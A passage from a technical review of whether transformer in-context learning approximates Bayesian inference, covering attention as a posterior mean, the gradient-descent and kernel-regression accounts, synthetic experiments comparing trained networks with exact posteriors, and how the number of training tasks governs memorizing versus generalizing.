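*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states that the match with attention holds for a single head whose projection matrices are the identity, so that keys, queries and values are the original vectors. Real heads have separately learned values. The induction head above matches on K and returns 7, so using its output as the next query would look up something else. Attractors describe the result of running attention repeatedly on the same memories, but a transformer layer takes only one step.

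### When attention weights are a posterior

That single step has an exact Bayesian meaning in one case. Suppose that a query q is one of several equally likely patterns plus Gaussian noise, with variance σ² in each coordinate. Bayes' rule gives

p(xᵢ | q) ∝ exp(−‖q − xᵢ‖² ÷ 2σ²)

The squared distance expands to ‖q‖² − 2q·xᵢ + ‖xᵢ‖². The first term is the same for every pattern, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. If the patterns all have the same length, the last term cancels too, which leaves

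p(xᵢ | q) = exp(q·xᵢ ÷ σ²) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ ÷ σ²)

These are the softmax weights with β = 1/σ². The attention output, Σ p(xᵢ | q) xᵢ, is therefore the posterior mean, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error.

Take the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the query (0.9, 0.3) and a noise variance of 0.25. The scores are 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 and 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. The first pattern is e^2.4, or about 11, times as probable as the second, so the weights are 0.917 and 0.083. Two other ways of using the same memory do worse:

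| Estimate of the original pattern | Result | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One attention step | (0.917, 0.083) | 0.153 |
| Repeated steps until the state settles | (0.979, 0.021) | 0.160 |
| The closest stored pattern | (1, 0) | 0.166 |

Repetition also discards information about the query. Every query closer to (1, 0) than to (0, 1) ends up at (0.979, 0.021), however ambiguous it was. With a noise variance of 0.5 or more, every query ends up at the midpoint. Repetition can therefore improve memory retrieval, in the sense of reaching an attractor, while making inference worse.

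When keys differ in length, attention weights can differ from the posterior probabilities. If the second pattern were (0, 2), its posterior probability would be 0.0007, but softmax attention would give it a weight of 0.23, because longer keys produce larger dot products. Unequal priors also need a correction, unless the more probable patterns appear more often among the keys, so that repetition supplies the prior. In the regression setting of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, attention's failure to discount repeated demonstrations is a flaw.

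Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, turned this link into a learning problem. Each prompt contains clean vectors drawn from an unknown distribution, then a noisy copy of another vector from the same distribution, and the model has to recover the original. The distribution changes from prompt to prompt, so the model can't store it in advance. They proved that if the vectors in a prompt all have the same length, a single softmax attention step approaches the Bayes-optimal estimate as the number of clean vectors grows.

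They then trained one-layer networks from random weights on prompts with 500 clean vectors in 16 dimensions. The networks reached nearly optimal error, and their weight matrices were close to multiples of the identity, as the theory predicts. The agreement was best for vectors drawn from random flat subspaces, where the product of the two learned multiples was 0.327, compared with a theoretical value of 1/3. For vectors in eight clusters, the learned β was 5.1, while the formula for perfectly tight clusters gives 10. A range of different weights produced nearly the same error in this task, so a network could have low error without matching the exact formula.

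In these results, the posterior is over the vector behind a noisy query. This is a narrower inference than in the Bayesian account, where the posterior is over the latent task, which here is the unknown distribution. The optimal estimate in Smart and colleagues' theorem assumes that this distribution is known. Attention approximates it with the vectors in the prompt, which works well with 500 of them. With only three or four, the ideal predictor would also have to average over the distributions that could have produced them, which the softmax formula does not do.

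### Gradient descent and kernel regression

Two other accounts describe attention as a learning algorithm that runs on the demonstrations. In the first, the algorithm is gradient descent. Consider a linear model that predicts w·x and has a squared-error loss over N demonstrations:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of size η from w = 0 gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ. For a new input x, the updated model predicts

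(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

This is linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. The inputs serve as keys, the labels as values and the new input as the query. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) uses this correspondence to construct weights that let one linear-attention layer reproduce one step of gradient descent. The layer doesn't need to compute the updated w explicitly.

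The second account is kernel regression, which averages the labels of the demonstrations according to how similar their inputs are to the new one:

prediction = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) ÷ Σ K(x, xᵢ)

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that standard attention already has this form, where K is the exponential of the scaled dot product.

An example shows when these methods agree with a Bayesian predictor. Suppose each label yᵢ is an unknown slope times the input xᵢ, plus noise with variance 1, and the slope has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior mean of the slope is Σxᵢyᵢ ÷ (Σxᵢ² + 1), a simple case of ridge regression. The table gives each method's prediction for the input 3. The gradient step has a fixed size, chosen to match the posterior mean on the first prompt, and the kernel is exp(x·xᵢ).

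| Demonstrations | Posterior mean | One gradient step | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1, 2 → 2 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| 1 → 1, 1 → 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gradient step doesn't divide by Σxᵢ² + 1, as the posterior mean does, so the two match on every prompt only if Σxᵢ² never changes. With several input dimensions, the inputs must also be uncorrelated and equally spread in all directions. Taking many steps can remove this restriction, because gradient descent on a loss with the right penalty for large weights converges to the posterior mean. Kernel regression with positive weights can't predict values outside the range of the labels it has seen, so it fails whenever the task requires extrapolation. It is exactly Bayesian in the noisy-pattern problem, where the answer is an average of stored items.

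Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on noise-free linear tasks with ten input dimensions and ten demonstrations. Its predictions almost matched those of one gradient descent step with the best step size, even on inputs larger than any in training. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with weights constructed to implement such a step gave a layer that performed as well as either. This is good evidence that the layer had learned gradient descent. It was not Bayesian, because ten noise-free demonstrations generally determine a ten-dimensional linear function completely, so the posterior mean would make no error, while one gradient step usually leaves some. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear-attention layer cannot do better than one such step, so the architecture kept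 the layer from reaching the posterior mean.

Deeper networks matched plain gradient descent less closely and did better than the same number of descent steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could account for this with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up convergence. For five layers, they had to fit ten extra parameters, and averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer preserved performance. The match was also worse with softmax attention.

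The construction by von Oswald and colleagues puts each input and its label in one token, while a language model receives them separately. When they put inputs and labels in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to combine neighbouring tokens in its first layer and perform about one step of gradient descent in its second. The first layer's role is similar to that of the first head in the induction circuit, so lookup and gradient descent may be parts of one mechanism.

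The evidence for kernel regression comes from a language model. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, start from the same kind of hidden Markov mixture as Xie and colleagues and prove that the Bayesian prediction approaches a kernel regression as demonstrations accumulate. Part of their error bound depends on how much the task's text differs from the pretraining text, and that part does not shrink with more demonstrations.

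Han and colleagues then tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They averaged the demonstrations' labels, weighted by the attention of individual heads. With the best heads, this average matched up to 89.2% of the model's answers and was correct up to 86.4% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the model itself. Two classifiers with those accuracies and unrelated errors would already agree on about 79% of reviews, which makes the 89.2% agreement less striking, especially as it comes from the best of many heads. Kernel regression also ignores the order of the demonstrations, so, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, it can't explain why order affects language models.

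### From possible to actual mechanisms

A construction, such as the one for gradient descent, is a set of weights worked out by hand. It proves that the architecture can perform a computation and gives an upper limit on the size needed, but training may find a different solution. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) constructs transformers for two methods of linear regression. One performs gradient descent and needs a hidden state whose size grows with d, the number of input dimensions. The other updates the exact ridge regression solution one demonstration at a time and needs a hidden state whose size grows with d².

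Akyürek and colleagues also trained transformers on such tasks. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was loose. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares, which is the Bayesian answer when the labels have no noise. Nearest-neighbour averaging, a simple kind of kernel regression, fit the deep model much less well. For eight input dimensions, a hidden size of 16 was enough to approach the ridge solution, far below the roughly 64 suggested by d², so the trained models apparently used a method that needs a smaller hidden size than the constructed one.

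Akyürek and colleagues looked for traces of the method by training small networks, called probes, to read quantities from the hidden states. The sum Σyᵢxᵢ became readable at around the seventh of 16 layers, and the least-squares weights at around the twelfth. This order fits both of their constructions, so it doesn't favour either. The probes also had to be nonlinear to read these quantities, whereas the constructions store them in a directly readable form. Probes can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

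Theorems about training give more support than constructions alone. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) notes that the early gradient-descent constructions did not cover training. It credits *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) with doing so, by showing that a simplified transformer learns to solve linear regression from its prompt when trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

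Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, study prompts that mix tokens from several documents, with a query that indicates which document matters. They prove that a two-layer softmax transformer can learn to select that document's tokens and make a prediction from them, with an error that shrinks with more training data at essentially the best possible rate. The proof requires clearly distinguishable documents and, like the error bounds of Zhang and colleagues, assumes that training finds the weights that best fit the data.

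Other equivalences hold for every attention layer, so they provide no evidence about what training has produced. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, prove that the output of any softmax attention layer, even one with random weights, equals the prediction of a second model after one gradient step. The loss in their theorem also contains the softmax denominator, which depends on the query, so each test input effectively has its own training problem. The Hopfield and kernel descriptions of softmax also apply to any softmax attention layer. To explain in-context learning, they need an additional claim about what a trained network's keys and values contain.

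### Context-gated retrieval

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, make such a claim. In a standard Hopfield network, the query alone determines what comes back. Their model adds a gate for each stored memory, and the context opens some gates more than others. The score of memory m, before the softmax, is

score(m) = similarity of m to the query + λ × gate(m)

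where λ sets the influence of the context. The gates of similar memories also suppress one another, and the result of retrieval feeds back into the gates.

Choraria and colleagues prove that the right memory receives a probability of at least 1 − ε if its score leads every rival's by

(1/β) × log [(1 − ε)(N − 1) ÷ ε]

where N is the number of memories. For 1,000 memories, a probability of 95% and β = 1, the required lead is 9.9. If similarity to the query supplies a lead of 6, the context has to supply the other 3.9. In the Curie prompt, the words "Marie Curie was" could favour "Polish", "born" and "a" about equally, while the demonstrations raise the scores of all nationalities. Only "Polish" gains from both.

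This model resembles Bayes' rule. The softmax exponentiates the sum of the query similarity and the gate term, which is the same as multiplying their exponentials. The similarity therefore acts as a log likelihood, and the gate term acts as a log prior set by the demonstrations. But the theory does not derive the gates from a posterior over tasks, so the context could have much more or less influence than under Bayes' rule.

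In a test on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, Choraria and colleagues treated each vocabulary token as a memory, represented by the vector the model uses to compute that token's score. They ran queries with and without demonstrations and averaged the difference in hidden states over many queries to get a context vector. They then added a multiple of this vector to the hidden state of a query without demonstrations. On the film-review task, accuracy reached about 86% at best, compared with about 95% when the demonstrations were in the prompt.

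The experiment tests only part of the theory, because it leaves out the feedback and the competition between gates. It only adds a context vector to a hidden state, which is the same operation as inserting a task vector. The result therefore supports the idea that much of the demonstrations' effect doesn't depend on the particular query, but it can't distinguish context-gated retrieval from other explanations of task vectors. The 86% comes from the best combination of layers and λ, so a combination fixed in advance might leave a larger gap.

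Choraria and colleagues also decoded the hidden states layer by layer. With demonstrations, the probabilities in the later layers became concentrated on the possible labels, while without them they stayed spread over many tokens. The theory predicts this, but a Bayesian predictor that had identified the task would narrow its predictions in the same way.

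## Can small transformers match exact posteriors?

When researchers design the process that generates the training data, they can calculate the posterior predictive distribution exactly. They can then test the Bayesian account directly by training a small transformer on sequences from that process and comparing its prediction with the exact one at every position.

Some measures test the match more strictly than others. KL divergence compares whole forecasts. Some experiments instead compare entropies, where the entropy of a forecast p is −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), or log₂ N bits for an even forecast over N outcomes. Two forecasts can have the same entropy but disagree completely, for example if one is spread evenly over ten possible answers and the other over ten impossible ones. Accuracy depends only on the top answer, so it is the weakest test of whether a model matches the posterior.

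### Documents generated by five tasks

Xie and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2021 with GINC, a synthetic dataset that follows their theory. Each hidden state of the Markov model pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, as a biography might pair Einstein with nationality. A fixed table gives the token for each pair. The five latent tasks differ only in how likely each property is to follow another.

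The training set contained 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. The test prompts had up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long, and accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the model was trained on only one task and when the prompts came from tasks outside the five training tasks. An ideal predictor would do no better in either case, because it would have no task to infer after training on only one, and its prior would exclude tasks it hadn't seen in training.

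These are the results for prompts with 64 examples of 10 tokens, using the smallest vocabulary of 50 tokens:

| Model | Validation loss | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

Xie and colleagues take the two larger transformers as a sign that size can improve in-context learning even when the loss stays the same. But the intervals overlap, and with a vocabulary of 150 the 12-layer model was slightly ahead, at 98.4% against 98.1%. The LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, is better evidence that a model can be more accurate in context without having lower loss. Its loss was slightly worse than that of the larger transformers, but its accuracy was at least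 11 points higher. This can happen because validation loss depends on ordinary documents and hardly at all on few-shot prompts.

When Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of each of ten four-example sets on the 4-layer transformer, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points within a set. This variation alone doesn't show that the transformer departed from Bayesian inference, because the ideal predictor for GINC doesn't treat the examples as independent and is also somewhat sensitive to their order. The experiment measured accuracy but not distance from the posterior, so it doesn't show how much of the variation was error.

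### Regression with a known prior

Regression allows a closer comparison, because the posterior mean often has a formula. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on noiseless linear functions of ten inputs. The first coefficient was 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine came from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose the first demonstration has a first input of 1, other inputs whose squares add up to 9, and a label of 3. The label has mean 3 in the first family and −3 in the second, with variance 9 in both. The odds for the first family are therefore e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and the posterior mean of the first coefficient is 2.28. A predictor that first identified the family and then solved the problem would use 3.

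The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the full posterior mean at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues also recovered the coefficients implied by the transformer's predictions. They kept the demonstrations fixed, collected predictions for 20 new inputs and solved the resulting equations. The coefficients were nearly identical to the posterior mean, which is much stronger evidence than matching errors alone because two predictors can be wrong by the same amount in different directions. This result also suggests that the network did not first recognise the task and then solve it in a separate step.

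If a transformer is Bayesian, its predictions should reflect the prior in its training data. Panwar and colleagues tested this with curves made of sine and cosine waves at frequencies from 1 to 10. A transformer trained on curves containing all ten frequencies showed no bias towards any of them when it had few demonstrations. Another was trained on a mixture of ten families of curves, where the first contained only frequency 1, the second contained frequencies 1 and 2, and so on. Low frequencies were more common in this mixture, and the transformer's predictions were biased towards them. When high frequencies were more common in the training data, the bias reversed, which would not have happened if it were a built-in tendency towards simple functions.

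The match did not hold outside the training families. In another experiment, each family used 10 of the 55 squares and pairwise products of ten inputs, which allows about 29 billion families. Transformers trained on a few families did badly on new ones, as the posterior for their training data would. With thousands of training families, they did about as well on new families as on familiar ones, but lost some of their advantage on the familiar ones. The exact generalizing predictor required too much computation, so Panwar and colleagues substituted a transformer trained on the full range of families. As the number of training families grew, the networks came to resemble this substitute, even though the memorizing predictor would have had a lower training loss. In simpler regression tasks, some networks approached the generalizing predictor early in training and later moved away from it.

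### Exclusion, filtering and recall

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra report even closer matches in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. In their controlled tests, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", every sequence has a freshly drawn latent variable, so the network can't succeed by memorizing particular cases.

The first test uses bijections, which are one-to-one mappings, between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The prompt lists inputs with their outputs, and the network has to predict the output for a new input. All mappings are equally likely, so the posterior predictive is even over the outputs that have not yet appeared. At the k-th query its entropy is

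log₂(20 − k + 1)

or 4.32 bits at the first query and 3.32 at the eleventh. There are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the exact entropy to within 0.003 bits on average, and its KL divergence from the posterior predictive was 0.0008 nats for new inputs.

This is very accurate, but the inference is simple. The exact Bayesian forecast depends only on which outputs have appeared, not on which inputs they belonged to. A network could match it by looking up the used outputs in the prompt, excluding them and dividing the probability evenly among the rest.

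The second test is hidden Markov filtering, which means keeping track of the current state of a process from what it emits. The process has five hidden states and five symbols. If T holds the probabilities of moving between states and E the probabilities of emitting each symbol, the posterior for state s after the symbol oₜ is

αₜ(s) ∝ E(oₜ | s) × Σ T(s | s′) αₜ₋₁(s′)

The sum moves the previous probabilities forward one step, and the factor E adjusts them for the new symbol. Each sequence has new matrices T and E, which are encoded in a header at the start. The header gives the network the rules of the process, so it only has to infer the current state. The Bayesian account of in-context learning concerns a harder problem, in which the rules themselves are unknown.

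*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* describes the network's prediction target as the next symbol in its theoretical section, but as the current hidden state in its description of the experiment. If the target was the hidden state, the network was trained on the true values of the latent variable, which ordinary next-token prediction never provides. The LSTM's results suggest that the target was the hidden state. The exact next-symbol forecasts in this task are fairly even, so a constant forecast of one fifth for each symbol would have an average entropy error below about 0.3 bits. The LSTM's error was 0.41 bits, although it did well on bijections. Hidden-state posteriors vary more, which makes an error of that size easier to explain.

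The transformer's average entropy error was 0.000075 bits at 20 steps, the training length, and rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.0288 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the smooth increase as strong evidence for a recursive procedure that works at any position. The error at 50 steps is still small, but it is almost 400 times the error at 20, so the procedure is not fully independent of length. A model can also be accurate at the training length and fail on longer sequences. A variant without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 at 50.

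Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give the same event, cannot exceed √(KL/2). For filtering, the reported KL divergence of 0.00011 nats allows a distance of at most 0.0074, but the paper reports 0.018. A comparison of architectures also lists the filtering error as 0.049 bits, more than 600 times the error given above. The paper attributes the larger error to a smaller transformer with 2.7 million parameters, but it gives the size of the more accurate transformer as 2.68 million. The stated width and depth of the more accurate model imply about 7 million parameters, so it may actually have been larger.

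The other two tests cover continuous quantities and lookup. In linear regression with three inputs and six noisy demonstrations, the KL divergence from the exact forecast was 0.034 nats, about 40 times that for bijections. In associative recall, the network has to look up one of 16 pairs in the prompt. The answer is certain, so this test measures retrieval and doesn't require weighing uncertain hypotheses.

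Agarwal and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, with Mamba, a newer recurrent design whose updates depend more flexibly on the input, and with MLPs, plain feed-forward networks without attention or recurrence:

| Architecture | Bijections, entropy error in bits | Filtering, entropy error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
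| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

They conclude that bijections require a network to accumulate evidence, filtering requires it to update probabilities as the state changes, and recall requires it to find items by content. Attention can find items by content directly, and Mamba scored lower on recall even with 2.5 times as many passes through the training data. Mamba's lead in filtering is less certain, because the better transformer had a far smaller error than Mamba.

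### Why LSTMs succeed on GINC and fail at filtering

GINC also requires filtering, and the LSTM beat every transformer on it. This is probably because GINC's five sets of transition probabilities and its table of tokens stay the same across documents, so training can store them in the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's memory then has to track only the probabilities of 500 combinations of task and hidden state (five tasks times 100 states), and it can use the same stored numbers for every update.

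The filtering task of Agarwal and colleagues uses new matrices in every sequence. The LSTM has to store the matrices from the header in its memory and multiply them by probabilities that are also changing, whereas a transformer can attend to the header at every step. Training an LSTM on the same task with fixed matrices would test this explanation.

The contrast also weakens the claim that LSTMs can handle only evidence about something fixed, because GINC's hidden states change at every token. But GINC measured accuracy, so the LSTM may have found the right answers without matching the posterior. *Learning Source Structure* cites further experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues in which both LSTMs and transformers reached the ideal predictor for their training data.

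### Comparing rival hypotheses

The bijection task did not require the network to detect a pattern in the mapping. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) adds mappings that have one. Half of its mappings on the numbers 0 to 15 are arbitrary bijections, and the other half are rotations, which add the same constant to every number and wrap around to 0 after 15.

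There are 16 rotations, and only one fits the first pair. Three pairs that fit a rotation therefore have probability 1/16 under the rotation hypothesis and 1/(16 × 15 × 14) under the alternative. The ratio is 210, so the posterior probability of a rotation is 0.995. It is still 0.5 after one pair and rises to 0.938 after two. The predictor gives the rotation's answer this probability plus a small share of the remainder, so an experimenter can calculate the posterior implied by a network's forecast.

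With the numbers as tokens, a transformer with 2.8 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million reached 0.005 bits. The networks failed when the symbols changed meaning in every sequence, even though a header gave the new order. The error was 1.28 bits for the small network and still 1.17 bits for one with 316 million parameters. A predictor that excluded used outputs but did not account for rotations would have an error of about 1.3 bits, so the networks had apparently learned little beyond excluding used outputs.

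Relabelling doesn't change the exact posterior, so the failure lies in what the network learned during training. Dalal and colleagues used two simpler tasks to locate the difficulty. A network learned to translate symbols into numbers using the header with 100% accuracy. When it also had to add a constant and translate the result back, it reached only 18.6%, where guessing would give 6.25%. With a relabelling that stayed the same throughout training, the error on the original task was 0.009 bits. To a transformer, the numbers 0 to 15 are presumably arbitrary labels too, so this version should be exactly as hard as the one with an error of 0.12 bits. Small gaps between such results may therefore reflect the training run more than the task.

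Mappings made of swaps gave a different result. In these, if 3 maps to 8 then 8 maps to 3, whatever the symbols mean. The small network distinguished swaps from arbitrary bijections with an error of 0.009 bits, even when the symbols changed in every sequence. Here lookup provides the evidence for a posterior over kinds of rule, because attention can match tokens to find an earlier pair and check whether the new one reverses it.

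Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, tested a related skill, deciding which of two distributions produced a new point. The best decision depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the point under one distribution divided by its probability under the other. In one task, both distributions are centred at zero but have different standard deviations, σ₀ and σ₁. In d dimensions the log of the ratio is

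d × ln(σ₀ ÷ σ₁) + ½‖x‖² × (1/σ₀² − 1/σ₁²)

For two-dimensional distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 2, points more than 1.92 from the centre are more likely to come from the wider one. The network has to estimate such a boundary from labelled demonstrations.

When the distributions had different standard deviations, a two-layer transformer was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for an oracle that knew the true values. When they instead had different means, the network reached 78.3% and the oracle 84.6%. The oracle knows parameters that even an ideal Bayesian predictor would have to estimate, so these gaps are upper limits on the accuracy lost to poor inference. In the task with different means, the correlation between the network's output and the true log ratio was 0.86 within the training range, but fell to 0.57 when the distributions lay much further from the origin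 than in training. Kernel regression matched the network poorly, although it partly succeeded in describing GPT-J.

### Predicting a network's errors

A Bayesian predictor with the wrong prior makes particular mistakes. If a network makes the same mistakes, its behavior is harder to explain by general skill at prediction. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke calculated how the ideal predictor for the training data would behave in unfamiliar conditions, then measured how trained transformers behaved in those conditions.

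They first trained one network on the two-coin prior from the earlier example and another on the uniform prior. On sequences from the two coins, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the exact Bayesian predictors for the two priors was 2.290 bits.

A harder test used 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of hidden values from 1 to 8. The two values follow separate Markov chains, and a predictor that knows this can learn from far fewer tokens than one that treats all 64 symbols separately. After training, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the symbols' meanings. The ideal predictor for the old meanings can no longer represent the process, so part of its excess loss should remain however long the sequence. In one condition, they predicted that 2.237 bits per token would remain. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor's excess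 loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309.

In another test, the process changed partway through the sequence. The predicted excess loss was 0.345 bits if both chains changed, twice the figure for one, and the measured value was 0.350. In these tests, the Bayesian account made accurate predictions outside the training distribution. The results differ from those of Panwar and colleagues' experiment with many families, where transformers did better on new families than the posterior for their training data would have. One possible reason is that the 64-symbol networks had trained on freshly drawn chains every time, so they had no limited set of tasks to memorize.

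Hidden structure took more capacity to learn. In a version with 16 symbols, the symbols were paired differently in every sequence, and the network had to infer the pairs. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers had an excess loss of about 0.14 bits, slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040 bits, close to the ideal predictor's 0.038. A small network's failure can therefore be due more to its size or training than to an inability of transformers to do the inference.

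### Recovering the prior from generated sequences

Predictors with different priors can make the same forecast. Before any tosses, a predictor with the two-coin prior and one with the uniform prior both give heads a probability of 0.5. But if each repeatedly draws a toss from its own forecast and adds it to the sequence, the first will nearly always end up with about 20% or 80% heads, while the second can end up with any share.

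*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses this idea to recover a trained network's implied prior. The network generates many long sequences from an empty prompt, and the share of heads in each is approximately one draw from the prior. If the prompt contains observed tosses, the shares are approximate draws from the posterior instead. In the paper's example, a network trained with a uniform prior saw 5 heads and 27 tails. The distribution of the shares of heads in its completed sequences closely matched the exact posterior, which has a mean of 6/34, or 0.176.

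Fitting a line to each generated regression sequence, and counting transitions in each generated Markov chain, showed that networks trained on only a few tasks had implied priors close to those tasks. The same method can check whether a network has learned a memorizing or a generalizing prior, even where the two make similar forecasts.

Comparing complete forecasts after every possible sequence would also reveal the prior in these settings, because those forecasts determine the probability of every sequence. But real tests cover only some contexts, and regression tests often compare only average predictions. Aswadi and colleagues give an example in which two posteriors imply the same average prediction, but one places probability near that average and the other places it on either side.

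Aswadi and colleagues' method depends on the network generating data that behave like data from a fixed latent task, so that the order of the observations stops mattering in the long run. Small errors could accumulate over a long sequence and violate this condition. On regression prompts from unfamiliar tasks, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing predictor. The researchers could not tell whether the network departed from both or the method had failed. It is also unknown whether the method works for large language models.

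### From synthetic sequences to natural text

The networks that match the posterior most closely were trained on sequences in the same format as the test prompts, so these experiments leave out the mismatch between training documents and few-shot prompts. The GINC experiments included that mismatch but measured only accuracy.

The synthetic tasks also have one narrow kind of latent variable and a prior that the experimenter chose. A network with millions of parameters can be trained on that problem alone, with fresh data at every step. A language model must share its capacity among countless tasks, many of them too rare to affect its training loss much. Success on the synthetic tasks therefore shows that a transformer can learn such inference by ordinary training, but not how often language models do so.

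Failure on these tests does not necessarily predict failure on other tasks or in larger models. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* argues that a model unable to implement Bayes' rule in these tests cannot do so in natural language. But the LSTM failed one filtering task and did well on another, which counts against this claim. Larger networks trained on more varied data might also learn operations that a small network does not learn, such as combining a relabelling with arithmetic.

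Dalal and colleagues also gave their tasks to leading language models. The models' forecasts changed in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but their errors were about 55 times as large as those of the small networks trained on these tasks. This figure is rough because it relies on a few samples and only the top five token probabilities. There is also no reason to expect a language model to start with even odds between rotations and arbitrary mappings, so part of its error could come from a different prior, even if it updated that prior correctly.

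## When small transformers recall training tasks and when they learn new ones

When the training data contain a limited number of tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss. The generalizing predictor does slightly worse on those tasks but can handle new ones. Small transformers can learn to approximate either predictor, depending on the number of tasks, the length of training and the size of the network.

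### Two predictors for linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, set up a case in which both predictors have exact formulas. The tasks are noisy linear functions, like those of Lin and Lee but without clusters. The researchers draw M coefficient vectors w from a standard normal distribution and reuse them throughout training, but they draw new inputs and new Gaussian noise with variance σ² for every sequence.

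The memorizing predictor starts with a probability of 1/M on each training vector. If Eᵢ is the sum of squared errors that vector wᵢ makes on the demonstrations, the likelihood of the labels under wᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ ÷ 2σ²). The posterior mean is therefore a weighted average of the training vectors:

w_mem = Σ πᵢ wᵢ, with πᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ ÷ 2σ²) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ ÷ 2σ²)

The generalizing predictor takes the whole normal distribution as its prior, with a density proportional to exp(−‖w‖² ÷ 2). Let the rows of X be the demonstrations' inputs and let y hold their labels. Prior times likelihood is then proportional to

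exp(−[‖y − Xw‖² + σ²‖w‖²] ÷ 2σ²)

The exponent is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the gradient to zero gives

w_gen = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty comes from the prior, and it matters more when the labels are noisier.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the two can differ. The training slopes are −1, 0.5 and 2, the noise variance is 0.25 and every input is 1. The table gives the estimated slope when the labels exactly follow a new slope of 1, and when they follow the training slope of 2.

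| Demonstrations | New slope 1: memorizing | New slope 1: ridge | Training slope 2: memorizing | Training slope 2: ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.98 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

The memorizing predictor is nearly right after one demonstration from the training slope. When the demonstrations come from the new slope, adding more makes its predictions worse. Each one multiplies the odds of a slope of 0.5 over a slope of 2 by about 4.5, so the predictor ends up relying almost entirely on 0.5, which is wrong.

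### A threshold in the number of training tasks

Raventós and colleagues used eight input dimensions, up to 16 demonstrations and a noise variance of 0.25. They trained their main transformer, which had eight layers, on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorizing predictor, so it was close to optimal on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The memorizing predictor also approaches ridge regression as the training tasks fill the task space, but much more slowly.

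One possible reason is that the network had too little training on each task to memorize it. To check this, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of training sequences without adding tasks. With between 2¹⁰ (1,024) and 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra training moved the network's predictions away from those of ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more tasks, it moved them closer, even though the memorizing predictor would have had a lower training loss. They call the number of tasks at which the effect reverses the "task diversity threshold".

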